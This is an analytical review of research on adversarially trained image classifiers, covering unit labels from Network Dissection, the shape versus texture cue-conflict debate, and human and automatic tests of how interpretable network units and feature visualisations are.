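Khan and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that recognising objects depends more on high-frequency patterns, which the attack can easily disrupt, while colour survives it. In a separate experiment, they followed a standard network through training and found that its units detected lines and textures first and objects later. The unit labels in the standard and robust CIFAR-10 networks were more similar at first and diverged after the fifth pass through the data. Adversarial training may therefore hold back a change that standard training would produce. The robust network was also less accurate, at 83% compared with 94%, and lower accuracy could itself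 be associated with fewer object detectors.

Bau and colleagues found a similar mix, with many texture detectors and relatively few object detectors, in self-supervised networks, which learn from tasks such as solving image puzzles instead of from category labels. Having more texture detectors than object detectors is therefore not unique to adversarially robust networks.

### Fewer concepts per unit, and smoother filters

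Chen and colleagues also counted how many different concepts each unit detects, this time accepting any concept with an IoU of at least 0.01. In AlexNet, robust units detected 22.43 concepts on average and standard units 26.07, and ResNet-50 showed a similar trend. They interpret this as a simplification in which each robust unit responds to fewer types of input, giving an attacker fewer ways to manipulate it.

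An IoU of 0.01 is a very low threshold for detection. If a concept covers 10% of the image area and is annotated in every image, a unit with strong activations at random positions would have about 10% of them on the concept, and 21% would be enough to count as detecting it. The concepts also overlap, so a single response to stripes could count as "striped", "banded" and "zebra". A fall from 26 to 22 could mean that units respond to fewer unrelated things, or that they respond more often to regions like sky, where few other annotations apply.

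Chen and colleagues used total variation to measure how smooth the filter weights are. They describe robust filters as much smoother on average, but this holds for only two of the three networks. In each cell below, the standard network's value comes first.

| | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unmodified photographs | 56.52% → 39.83% | 69.78% → 43.57% | 76.13% → 57.90% |
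| Mean total variation of filters | 110.20 → 63.59 | 36.53 → 22.79 | 18.35 → 19.96 |
| Accuracy with Gaussian noise added | 10.79% → 55.95% | 56.36% → 26.56% | 45.72% → 33.57% |

In ResNet-50 the first layer did look smoother, but the average over its layers went slightly the other way.

The last row bears on Chen and colleagues' proposed explanation that smooth filters stop pixel-level noise at the entrance to the network. When they added mild Gaussian noise to photographs, the activation maps in the robust AlexNet's first layer barely changed, while the standard AlexNet's became rougher. But AlexNet was the only network whose robust version classified noisy photographs better than its standard version. The robust GoogLeNet also had smoother filters, yet its accuracy under noise was less than half the standard version's, even though the test used only photographs that both versions had classified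 correctly without noise. Smooth filters may contribute to robustness, but they don't guarantee resistance to ordinary noise.

### Texture units in networks that favour shape

Comparing the labels with the networks' decisions gives the most puzzling result. Chen and colleagues used the cue-conflict test, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2018. Its pictures combine the shape of one category with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Answering "cat" counts as a shape decision, and answering "elephant" as a texture decision.

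Averaged over the three architectures, standard networks classified pictures by shape about 25% of the time and robust networks about 67%. For ResNet-50, the figures were 22% and 70%. These percentages exclude pictures for which the network gave neither of the two "correct" answers, which made up 27% to 44% of the 1,200 pictures, depending on the network.

Robust networks have more texture detectors than standard networks, yet rely less on texture. This apparent contradiction comes partly from the word "texture", which Network Dissection applies to patterns such as "striped", "banded" and "spiralled". A unit that responds to bands may also respond to the straight side of a bottle, and later layers can combine many such responses into an outline.

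To see what these units contribute, Chen and colleagues ran an ablation test on the two versions of AlexNet:

1. Set one channel's output to zero.
2. Run the cue-conflict pictures through the network again.
3. Count the pictures that the network had classified by shape and now classifies differently. This is the unit's Shape score.
4. Do the same for pictures it had classified by texture, which gives the Texture score.

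Two units with texture labels contributed quite differently to classification. One, a unit in the standard AlexNet labelled "spiralled", had a Shape score of 18 and a Texture score of 22, and its top photographs included car wheels and clocks. Removing it changed some answers that had depended on the shape of a clock and others that had depended on the texture of a bicycle. The other unit, labelled "cobwebbed", had a Shape score of 3 and a Texture score of 17, and seemed to help with animal fur.

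On average, texture detectors in the standard AlexNet had Texture scores almost twice as high as their Shape scores. In the robust AlexNet, the two scores were about equal for texture, colour and object detectors. Chen and colleagues conclude that robust units are mostly generalists, which detect low-level features useful for both texture-based and shape-based decisions, and that a single label doesn't fully describe what a unit does. They recommend extending Network Dissection's categories to include patterns such as single lines and silhouettes.

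The second conclusion is well supported, but the first depends on how one reads the scores. The scores count changed decisions, and the two networks made shape and texture decisions in different proportions. The standard AlexNet made about 2.8 texture decisions for every shape decision. If removing a unit changed the same fraction of each, its Texture score would be 2.8 times its Shape score. The observed ratio was just under two, so shape decisions were, if anything, easier to disrupt. The robust AlexNet made about 1.9 shape decisions for every texture decision, so equal scores mean that a texture decision was nearly twice as likely to change.

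After this correction, the texture detectors look more important for shape decisions in the standard network and for texture decisions in the robust one, the reverse of the pattern in the raw scores. This may be because the rarer kind of decision in each network is closer to the borderline, and so easier to change by removing any units. Removing random units of similar strength would help to show whether the effect is specific to the texture detectors.

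A network trained on stylised images gives better evidence about the cause of the shift. Geirhos and colleagues had trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs with randomly altered textures, without any adversarial perturbations. Chen and colleagues found that this network made 81% of its decisions by shape and, like the robust ResNet-50, had more colour and texture detectors and fewer object and part detectors than the standard one. When Geirhos and colleagues trained it further on ordinary photographs, it made about 80% of its decisions by texture and gained object and part detectors. The shift in labels therefore doesn't require adversarial training. It may occur whenever training makes fine textures unreliable as evidence, and units for dogs or cats may depend on fur more than their labels suggest.

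### Do object detectors respond to real objects?

The counts above come from unperturbed images. In *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, Dong, Su and colleagues (2017) had earlier studied how adversarial attacks change what a unit appears to detect, and reported an improvement after adversarial training. They made ten adversarial versions of each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, designed so that AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18 would all misclassify them as chosen wrong categories. For each unit, they then compared the 1% of real photographs that activated it most with the 1% of adversarial ones that did.

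One late unit in VGG-16 responded to birds' heads in real photographs. In adversarial images, it responded to many different objects, most of which the network misclassified as birds. It did not respond to adversarial images that actually showed birds. Dong and colleagues called such units "dummy" object detectors because their responses matched the network's wrong answer instead of the visible object.

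To test this across many units, they first measured how specific each unit was:

$$LC = p^{\top} C p, \qquad C_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{d_{ij}^2}{2}\right)$$

Here p is the share of a unit's top real photographs in each category, and d is the distance between two categories in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. A unit whose top photographs all come from one category scores 1. If the photographs split evenly between two categories two steps apart, the score is 0.57, and if they spread evenly over 100 unrelated categories, it is 0.01. Five volunteers compared 2,000 pairs of units by eye, and their judgments of which unit detected the higher-level concept matched the score 84% to 89% of the time.

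Dong and colleagues then compared the categories of each unit's top real photographs with those of its top adversarial images. They did this twice, labeling the adversarial images once by what they really showed and once by the wrong category the attack aimed for. In the standard networks, the more specific a unit was, the less its top adversarial images matched its top photographs in true category and the more they matched in the attack's target category. After adversarial training, the match in true category stayed high even for specific units. They concluded that the units now responded to true objects and parts.

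This result is less impressive for two reasons. First, they tested the adversarially trained networks on adversarial images designed to fool the original networks. The original networks classified fewer than 0.4% of these images correctly, but the adversarially trained ones classified 41% to 46% correctly, so many of the images no longer worked as attacks. Second, the adversarially trained networks were right only 4% to 10% of the time against a single-step attack that could change each colour value by up to 5 out of 255. Their units might look like dummy detectors again if someone ranked images made to fool these networks.

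The training objective also included a term that penalised differences between a photograph's activations and those of its adversarial version in the last convolutional layer. The similarity found for units in that layer was therefore partly a training target, and the result may not apply to adversarial training without such a term.

A robust network can have fewer object detectors than a standard one and still have more reliable ones, because the number of units with a label is separate from how well those labels hold under attack. For example, a standard network could have 100 units labeled as dog detectors that all respond to an image of a school bus altered to fool the network, while a robust one has 70 that respond only to dogs.

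The two studies also examined different kinds of robust networks. Dong and colleagues continued training standard networks on a mixture of real and adversarial photographs, which reduced accuracy by only 2 to 5 percentage points. Chen and colleagues' robust networks were trained only on perturbed photographs from the start and lost 17 to 26 points. Continuing to train a standard network on a mixture may preserve its object detectors and make them somewhat more reliable, while training only on perturbed photographs from the start may prevent many such detectors from forming.

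No result described here shows that both effects occur in one network. Chen and colleagues didn't rank adversarial images, and Dong and colleagues didn't count units by concept. A direct test would be to find one robust network's remaining object detectors with Network Dissection, then rank adversarial images made against that network. The test should compare equally specific units, because colour and texture detectors would probably pass easily. A small perturbation changes the colours in a photograph very little.

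### Larger patterns and stronger edges

Some of the difference between robust and standard networks may be more about the size of the features than about whether they are objects or textures. Itazuri, Fukuhara and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?*, trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 with a single-step attack and a small L-infinity budget, about 1.3/255. They made synthetic images for four randomly chosen units in each convolutional layer. In deeper layers, the robust networks' images contained larger structures and less small, colourful clutter than the standard networks' images.

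Synthetic images alone can't show whether robust networks use larger patterns, since removing noise from an image can make the remaining pattern look larger. Itazuri and colleagues also tested the networks on altered photographs. With repeated median filtering, which removes weak edges and fine detail while keeping strong edges, the robust networks became more accurate than the standard ones. With Gaussian blur, which softens all edges, both kinds lost accuracy and the gap between them stayed about the same. If robust networks simply used larger patterns, they should have lost less accuracy than standard ones under blur too. The results suggest that they depend more on strong edges.

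Reversing the colours of the photographs reduced the robust ResNet-50 to 33% of its original accuracy and the standard version to 43%. Itazuri and colleagues treat these reductions as similar, but the difference is at least consistent with the extra colour detectors that Chen and colleagues and Khan and colleagues found.

### Has the shape result held up?

Later researchers have replicated the cue-conflict result many times. Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper (2023), in *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training*, found it in three sizes of ResNet and in a vision transformer, with both L2 and L-infinity training. With adversarial training, ResNet-50 gave the shape answer for 44% of all cue-conflict pictures, up from 17%, compared with 78% for people. But its accuracy fell sharply on other tests, for example from 84% to 32% on pictures with altered contrast.

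Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, found that robust networks were best at recognising concepts and resisting attacks when they made shape and texture decisions about equally often, so more shape decisions are not always better. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), an adversarially trained network still made far fewer shape decisions than people did, and it grouped photographs mainly by scene rather than by the shapes in them.

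The dispute is mainly about whether the cue-conflict test measures a preference for shape at all. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (Tartaglini, Vong and Lake, 2022) found that every network tested made more shape decisions when the background texture was less prominent. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) points out that the original pictures cover both the background and the object with the texture, and that this texture also carries colour and pieces of outline.

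Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information from images at a time. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they destroyed local shape by cutting the image into a 6 by 6 grid and shuffling the pieces. By this measure, standard networks already depended mainly on local shape, so describing adversarial training as a shift from texture to shape may get the starting point wrong.

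Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) challenge the result for robust networks in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. They object that the shape percentage is only a ratio, so a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures scores the same as one that recognises 80% and 20%. They built separate pictures for each cue, with white contours on black for shape and rearranged patches from inside objects for texture. Each network's score is the average of 1/r, where r is the rank it gives the correct category. A picture counts 1 if the correct category ranks first and one half if it ranks second.

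A ResNet-50 trained with an L2 budget of 3 had a shape score of 0.49, down from 0.56 for the standard network, and a texture score of 0.50, down from 0.57. Both scores fell by nearly the same amount, so the balance between them hardly changed. Across 12 robust networks, Kim and colleagues found no significant change in preference (p = 0.489), although the old test showed a large change for the same networks.

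Their null result also calls for caution, because they assumed in advance that adversarial training should affect neither preference and took the lack of change as evidence that their test works. When they used categories with less distinctive shapes and textures, the robust networks did differ significantly from the standard one (p = 0.006). In their comparison of benchmarks, Burgert and colleagues' test also showed a significant change, while Tartaglini and colleagues' test did not.

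The answer seems to depend on what kind of shape the pictures contain. These results are all for ResNet-50 with an L2 budget of 3:

| Pictures | Source | Standard | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-and-white versions of photographs | Chen and colleagues | 17% | 54% |
| Silhouettes | Chen and colleagues | 4% | 22% |
| Silhouettes | Gavrikov and colleagues | 48% | 61% |
| Edge drawings | Gavrikov and colleagues | 24% | 26% |
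| Sketches | Gavrikov and colleagues | 61% | 59% |
| White contours (average of 1/r) | Kim and colleagues | 0.56 | 0.49 |

The robust networks did better on filled shapes, but about the same or worse on shapes made of lines, except that the smaller ResNet-18 improved on edge drawings from 18% to 28%. This pattern fits the evidence for detectors of larger structures and colour, since such units can respond to the broad area of a solid dark shape but have little to respond to in a thin line. This would also make the texture detectors in robust networks less puzzling, because a unit that responds to broad, uniform regions can help recognise a silhouette whatever label Network Dissection gives it.

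## Do people understand the units of robust networks better?

A person who sees recognisable synthetic images and a simple label for a unit may still be unable to predict how it will respond to a new photograph. Several experiments have tested whether people can make this prediction after seeing images that explain the unit. One of them compared a standard and a robust version of the same network.

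### The forced-choice test

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, developed the test that most later experiments use. A typical trial has four steps:

1. The screen shows nine reference images that activate the unit very strongly and nine that activate it very weakly. They are either all synthetic or all photographs.
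2. Between the two sets are two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's range.
3. The participant picks the photograph that they think activates the unit more, and rates their confidence from 1 to 3.
4. The screen shows the correct answer.

Someone who guesses is right half the time. Borowski and colleagues wanted to know how helpful the images could be at best, so they took the new photographs from the extremes, where the difference should be easiest to see.

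In the first experiment, ten people who knew about convolutional networks judged 45 units of GoogLeNet. They were right 82% (± 4 percentage points) of the time with synthetic images and 92% (± 2) with photographs, where the margins are two standard errors. Without reference images, they did little better than chance. They were also more confident with photographs than with synthetic images, and gave correct answers 3.7 seconds faster on average.

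A second experiment had 23 participants, 13 of them non-experts, and covered 80 units. Accuracy with photographs was 91%, almost the same as before, but accuracy with synthetic images was only 72%. Experts did no better than non-experts. When participants saw just one strongly activating image instead of 18 references, they scored 73% with a photograph and about 65% with a synthetic image.

The score dropped from 82% to 72% although the network and the visualisation method hadn't changed. That drop is as large as the gap between synthetic images and photographs in the first experiment. Different units and participants can evidently shift the score by ten percentage points, so scores for two networks are hard to compare unless they come from the same experiment.

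Photographs might seem to have an unfair advantage over synthetic images, because the images that people must judge are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose is to explain how units respond to natural images. That is a good reason to use photographs in the test, but it means the test misses other ways synthetic images could be useful. For example, a noisy image may be a good guide to attacking a unit without helping anyone choose between two ordinary photographs. They also caution that their results don't show whether the images are helpful for other purposes, such as comparing networks.

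### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

Supporters of synthetic images argue that they isolate the cause of a unit's activation better than photographs do. If so, they should be especially useful for predicting how the unit's activation will change when someone alters a photograph. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this, again on GoogLeNet.

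They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit and covered part of each with a plain square, 90 pixels wide. They put the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more. Someone who knew that the unit detected dogs' heads, for example, would pick the copy in which the head was visible.

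Five groups of 50 crowd workers each saw a different kind of reference image:

| Reference images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Synthetic images | about 67% |
| Photographs | 66–67% |
| A mixture of both | 66–67% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

Synthetic images had no clear advantage over the other kinds, and every kind helped only a little. Someone who knew nothing about the unit would have been right 63% of the time by always choosing the copy with the main object uncovered. The two lead researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowd workers, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the workers' low scores.

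The task may have hidden some differences between the explanations. In some trials the two squares had similar effects on the unit, and people tended to do worse on those. A square of fixed size also can't cover exactly the part of the image that matters. So although the experiment doesn't support the claim that synthetic images reveal causes better, it isn't strong evidence that all four kinds of image are equally informative.

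### Nine networks in one test

Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) applied the forced-choice test to nine networks. Most comparisons concerned size, architecture and training data, but one compared a standard ResNet-50 to a ResNet-50 trained adversarially with an L2 budget.

They chose 84 units from each network, first drawing a layer at random and then a unit within it, so that later layers, which have more units, wouldn't dominate the sample. For each network and each kind of reference image, at least 63 crowd workers completed 40 trials, which gave answers from 30 people for each unit. Of more than 130,000 responses, 76,000 passed the quality checks.

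Zimmermann and colleagues used a pilot study to choose the number of units. In the pilot, they and their coworkers judged units from GoogLeNet and the robust ResNet-50. The two networks' average scores differed by 10 percentage points, and the standard deviation between units was 15 points. The researchers decided that a 10-point difference would matter in practice and calculated that they needed about 86 units per network to detect it reliably.

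The study was much less able to detect small differences. If units vary as much as they did in the pilot, the difference between two networks' averages has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, before correcting for multiple comparisons. A robust network could therefore be three points better or worse than a standard one without the study detecting it.

### Making synthetic images comparable

Zimmermann and colleagues found that the settings tuned for GoogLeNet didn't work well for other networks. The best values sometimes differed even between two units in the same layer. The number of ascent steps and the weight of the diversity term seemed especially important.

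A fixed diversity weight, like a fixed penalty weight, can favour one network because it has more effect when activations are smaller. The synthetic images for the network with smaller activations would be more varied but excite its units less fully. More diversity also slows the ascent, so the number of steps that is enough for one unit may be too few for another.

Zimmermann and colleagues therefore set the weight separately for each unit:

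1. Find the strongest activation that any photograph in the dataset produces.
2. Make synthetic images without the diversity term, and check that they exceed this activation.
3. Add the diversity term with a weight of 1, and multiply the weight by ten until the images no longer reach the photographs' maximum.
4. Search between the last weight that worked and the first that failed, and keep the largest one that works.

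Each ascent ran for at least 2,500 steps and ended once the average gradient size stopped falling. Making one set of images took 2 to 90 minutes.

This procedure removes an obvious source of bias by equalising how strongly the images activate the units, but the images can still differ in how easy they are to interpret. Two images can both exceed the photographs' maximum activation even if one is full of noise. The other parts of the recipe, such as the random movements, still came from work on GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues left out the two vision transformers because they found no method they considered sound for those models.

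### The robust network did better with synthetic images

With synthetic images, people scored significantly higher on the robust ResNet-50 than on the standard one. They also scored higher on it than on every other network except GoogLeNet. The method for generating the images included measures against noise, so the advantage isn't limited to the unconstrained ascent that Engstrom and colleagues used.

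Photographs still helped people far more than synthetic images did for every network, including the robust one. With photographs, people were right about 80% of the time for all nine networks, and most differences between networks weren't significant. With synthetic images, average accuracy was roughly between 55% and 75%, according to a plot in Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*.

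Zimmermann and colleagues found no practically important difference between the networks in how well people did with photographs. If robust training made the units themselves much easier to understand, people should have done better with the robust network here too. This suggests that most of its advantage lies in the synthetic images and not in how its units respond to photographs. The margin of error still allows for a small real improvement, and photographs may be so helpful that they hide part of it.

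GoogLeNet's strong result also suggests that the settings still mattered, since researchers had developed the recipe for that network. But GoogLeNet did well with photographs too, so its units may just be easier to understand.

When people judged from photographs, their confident answers were more often correct than their less confident ones for almost all networks. With synthetic images, this held for two networks at most. A unit that was easy to understand from photographs wasn't necessarily easy to understand from synthetic images. Scores for the two image types were moderately correlated in a few networks, but there was no general pattern.

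Zimmermann and colleagues also expected people to do better with units that respond at one clear spot in an image, or that respond to only a few images, but neither property was strongly related to the scores. They released the participants' responses as a dataset, *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which includes each person's choice, confidence and reaction time.

### Less extreme photographs

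The 80% accuracy was measured with extreme test photographs. Out of about 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, the strongly activating test images ranked between about 181st and 200th for their unit, just below those used as references. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with strongly activating photographs from the 99th percentile, which would rank around 12,800th, and weakly activating ones from the 1st percentile. They kept the same reference images.

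Accuracy fell sharply when the references were photographs and almost to chance when they were synthetic images. Zimmermann and colleagues also tried test photographs from the 95th and 85th percentiles, using only photographs as references, and these made the task even harder. Units that were easy in the original test didn't reliably stay easy.

The harder test might be unfair if a unit responds to one thing at the very top of its range and to something else below it, because the references would then explain the wrong behaviour. Zimmermann and colleagues checked the activations of 15 GoogLeNet units and found a single peak that tapered off smoothly, with no separate group of extreme images, so they concluded that the test was fair. But a smooth distribution doesn't rule out a change in content. Oikarinen and Weng found that the photographs a little further down a unit's ranking often show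 quite different things from those at the top.

Either way, people who had seen the images that activate a unit most strongly could say much less about its ordinary strong responses. Zimmermann and colleagues ran this version only on the standard ResNet-50 and a ResNet-50 trained with CLIP's method, so it is unknown whether people would have the same difficulty with robust units.

### An automatic score

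Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing every unit of GoogLeNet with people would cost about $25,000. In their 2024 paper, they replaced the participants with a program that solves the same trials. The program uses DreamSim, a measure of image similarity trained to match human judgements.

For each test photograph, the program calculates its average similarity to the strongly activating references and its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. It then takes the difference, which shows how much better the photograph fits the strong set. The larger this difference is for the correct photograph than for the wrong one, the more likely the program is to be right:

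$$p = \sigma\Big(\alpha\big[\,(s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^+,E^-)) - (s(q^-,E^+) - s(q^-,E^-))\,\big]\Big)$$

Here q⁺ and q⁻ are the strongly and weakly activating test photographs, E⁺ and E⁻ are the two sets of references, and s is the average similarity. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and α sets how quickly the probability rises. The average of p over 20 trials is the unit's Machine Interpretability Score.

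Suppose the correct photograph has a similarity of 0.5 to the strong references and 0.2 to the weak ones, while the wrong photograph has a similarity of 0.3 to both. The differences are 0.3 for the correct photograph and 0 for the wrong one. With an α of 6, the probability of a correct choice is about 0.86. If the differences were equal, it would be 0.5.

The program's scores closely match people's. Across the networks in the 2023 experiment, its average scores correlated with the human ones at 0.98. For single units the correlation was 0.80, close to the highest expected value of 0.82, given the random variation in 30 people's answers. Zimmermann and colleagues fitted only α to the human data, using 5% of the units.

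They also made predictions about units that no one had tested. From GoogLeNet and the standard ResNet-50, they picked the 42 units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, and tested them on 236 new participants. As predicted, people did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, with randomly chosen units in between.

### Where the robust network ranks

Zimmermann and colleagues then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, using photographs as references. The networks' averages ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet at the top. The networks differed mostly in their worst units, while the best units were similar across networks.

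The robust ResNet-50 ranked slightly below the standard one. It also ranked lower when Zimmermann and colleagues compared networks by the 5th percentile of their units' scores. But when they used less extreme test photographs, from the 2nd and 98th percentiles, the robust network ranked higher.

The score therefore gives no consistent answer about which network is easier to understand. Both rankings include every unit, so the reversal doesn't come from a small sample. The reversal may mean that robust units respond more consistently below the top of their range. However, Zimmermann and colleagues validated the score mainly on extreme photographs, and they didn't run the harder version with people for the robust network.

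More accurate networks tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. From this trend alone, one would expect a robust ResNet-50, which is less accurate than a standard one, to score higher, but it scored lower on extreme photographs. The trend also depends on the measure. Dreyer and colleagues found that smaller and less accurate convolutional networks usually did worse on automatic measures of clarity and similarity, which had correlations above 0.74 with human judgements.

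### Why an untrained network can score well

Zimmermann and colleagues also followed a ResNet-50 through training. Its average score was already above chance before training, when its weights were random. The images that activated its units most strongly showed that the units depended heavily on colour.

This is partly because of how these experiments define a unit's activation. If a filter's outputs are averaged over the whole image, without setting negative values to zero, each weight is applied to every pixel except some at the border. Border effects aside, the average therefore depends only on how much red, green and blue the image contains, not on how the pixels are arranged. Later layers are more complicated, but a random network can still produce units that respond mainly to overall colour, and both people and programs can easily tell an orange photograph from a blue one.

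After the first pass through the training data, the average score rose to about 0.93. It then declined while accuracy kept improving. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns simple detectors, such as those for colours and basic shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones that are harder to recognise. The images for some of the units with the largest declines fit this hypothesis.

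A high score therefore shows that the images that activate a unit most strongly look alike and differ visibly from those that activate it least. It doesn't show that the unit detects anything interesting or anything the network needs. A unit that detects the color orange can score as high as one that detects dogs, and perhaps higher.

Robust networks appear to have more colour detectors than standard ones, which could explain some of the robust ResNet-50's advantage with synthetic images. A synthetic image filled with orange probably explains an orange detector almost as well as nine orange photographs do, while a synthetic dog may be much less clear than a photograph of one. If so, people did better partly because the robust network had more units that detect things that are easy to show in a synthetic image. Comparing the two networks only on units with the same kind of label, such as colour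 or object, would help to test this.

The extra colour detectors should also have raised the robust network's automatic score with photographs. The network still ranked slightly lower on extreme photographs, so the effect was probably either small or offset by something else.

### Getting the answer right without understanding the unit

A person can pass the forced-choice test with only a vague idea of what the unit detects. If the unit detects dogs' muzzles and the two photographs show a dog and a bowl of soup, someone who thinks it detects animals, or brown fur, will choose correctly. Distinguishing between these ideas would require two photographs of dogs, one with the muzzle hidden.

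The participant may also rule out the wrong photograph without understanding what activates the unit. If all the weakly activating references show corn and one of the new photographs does too, the participant can choose the other one. In the experiments of Borowski and colleagues, three participants reported that the weakly activating images had been important for their decisions.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters by replacing the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of each unit's ranking, which should give almost no information about what activates it. If people relied only on the strong references, their accuracy should have dropped to 50%. Instead it was 60.0% for the standard ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the transformer ViT-B/32.

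In the 2023 experiment, ResNet-50 scored 83% with photographs and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. After Colin and colleagues subtracted the new baselines, ViT-B/32 scored higher, at about 26 points above its baseline compared with 23 for ResNet-50.

Subtraction is one reasonable correction. Another is to divide the gain by the largest possible gain, which is 40 points from a starting score of 60% and 46.4 points from 53.6%. By this measure, people achieved 57.5% of the possible improvement for ResNet-50 and 56.9% for ViT-B/32, so the two networks are practically equal. The control experiment shows convincingly that raw scores for different networks aren't comparable, but it doesn't establish that the transformer is easier to understand.

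Colin and colleagues didn't measure a baseline for a robust network. If the weakly activating images of robust units are more uniform, people could rule out the wrong answer more often, and the network's score would rise without people better understanding what activates its units. The same could happen in the synthetic-image version of the test, which also shows images generated to activate the unit as little as possible. If these are also clearer for the robust network, they could account for part of its advantage. Repeating the test without them would show how much of the advantage remains.

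### Tests without a second photograph

Colin and colleagues proposed two tests that don't include a wrong photograph for participants to rule out. In both, participants see a synthetic image, nine photographs that strongly activate the unit, and heatmaps of the regions responsible.

In the first test, the participant sees a new photograph and clicks where they think the feature is active. A click scores 0 at the point of weakest activation, 0.5 at a point of average activation, and 1 at the point of strongest activation. This is more demanding than choosing between two whole images, because someone who mistakes a muzzle detector for an animal detector may click on the tail.

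In the second test, the participant describes the feature in their own words. A program then measures how well the description fits the image regions that strongly activate the unit, and how similar different people's descriptions are. Measuring fit is necessary because people could agree on a wrong description.

Colin and colleagues applied the tests to six vision transformers, none of them adversarially trained, and analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. They studied features from sparse autoencoders instead of single units, because single units often respond to several unrelated things. For each network, they chose the features most important for its predictions on the same 559 photographs, to compare features with similar roles.

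The larger of the two transformers trained on labelled photographs had the highest score on the clicking test, at 86 out of 100. The four general-purpose models of the same size scored between 71 and 80, and people also agreed less about what their features showed. Accuracy on other tasks didn't explain the difference. Features active in small, well-defined regions were easier to understand, whereas the 2023 experiment had found no strong relation of this kind for single units.

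Other researchers have begun to use AI systems as raters. Zhou and colleagues' comparison of visualisation methods had GPT-5.4 and a Gemini model rate images alongside four people, and both models gave their highest scores to the method that the people scored highest. Using AI raters could make it affordable to test more networks. But agreeing with people on the best of three methods is much easier than correctly judging how well a person would understand a particular unit.

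Colin and colleagues' results also give a reason not to rely on how clear an explanation seems. People were most confident describing features from DINOv2, a model trained without labels, but they did worst on those features in the clicking test and agreed least about what they showed. The more recognisable synthetic images of robust networks could create the same false confidence, and ratings of how clear the images look wouldn't reveal it.

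## Do synthetic images show how a unit treats real ones?

A synthetic image can be tested against the network's activations as well as people's predictions. A synthetic image and a photograph may both excite a unit strongly even though the layers below produce the two responses in quite different ways. The synthetic image would then reveal little about how the unit processes the photograph.

### Comparing activations layer by layer

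Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, turned this concern into a sanity check. They reasoned that photographs of cats share features such as paws, so they should activate similar units on their way through the network. A good synthetic image for "cat" should activate those units too. They applied the check to GoogLeNet's output units, because each of these has a known category that it is supposed to detect:

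1. Choose ten ImageNet categories at random and make ten synthetic images for each with the standard 2017 recipe.
2. Run these images and ordinary photographs through the network and record all the activations in each layer. Leave out photographs that the network misclassifies.
3. For a pair of images, calculate the Spearman rank correlation between their activations in a layer. It is 1 if both images put the layer's activations in the same order, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.
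4. Average the correlations for three kinds of pair: two photographs of the same category, two photographs of different categories, and a synthetic image with a photograph of the same category.

Any two images may correlate to some extent in a given layer, so the raw figure means little. Geirhos and colleagues therefore rescaled it using the two kinds of photograph pair as baselines:

$$s = \frac{\rho_{\text{synthetic}} - \rho_{\text{different}}}{\rho_{\text{same}} - \rho_{\text{different}}}$$

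Suppose that in some layer the average correlation is 0.40 between photographs of the same category, 0.30 between photographs of different categories, and 0.32 between synthetic images and photographs of their own category. The score is then 0.2, because the synthetic images' correlation is only a fifth of the way from the different-category baseline to the same-category one.

The score was close to 0 in roughly the first two thirds of GoogLeNet's layers, meaning that a synthetic image for a category resembled photographs of that category about as little as photographs of other categories did. The score rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

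Low similarity in the earliest layers wouldn't matter much, since a useful synthetic image could have different edges and colours from a photograph, as Geirhos and colleagues accept. But the low scores continued into layers that researchers usually describe as detecting parts of objects. The rise at the end is weaker evidence of similar processing than it seems, because the ascent raises the activation of the output unit itself. Activations can be similar near the output even if they arose along different paths through the network.

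The method may exaggerate the difference because it is sensitive to layout. The largest layer in the comparison has 802,816 values, or 64 channels on a 112 by 112 grid, so the correlation compares the images position by position. Two images with the same features in different places can score low. Photographs of one category often have a similar layout, with the object near the middle, while synthetic images tend to repeat a pattern across the whole frame. Averaging each activation map over all positions before calculating the correlation would show how much of the gap comes from layout.

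### Are the images just unusual?

Synthetic images look unlike anything in ImageNet, and a network might process any unfamiliar image differently. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues recalculated the two baselines with photographs from other collections. ImageNet-V2 has the same categories as ImageNet, but accuracy on it is typically 10 to 15 percentage points lower. NINCO contains only objects outside ImageNet's categories.

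Photographs of the same category in these collections still resembled each other much more than synthetic images resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that an ordinary change of image collection can't explain the result. Either unfamiliarity plays no role, or synthetic images are much further from ImageNet than NINCO is.

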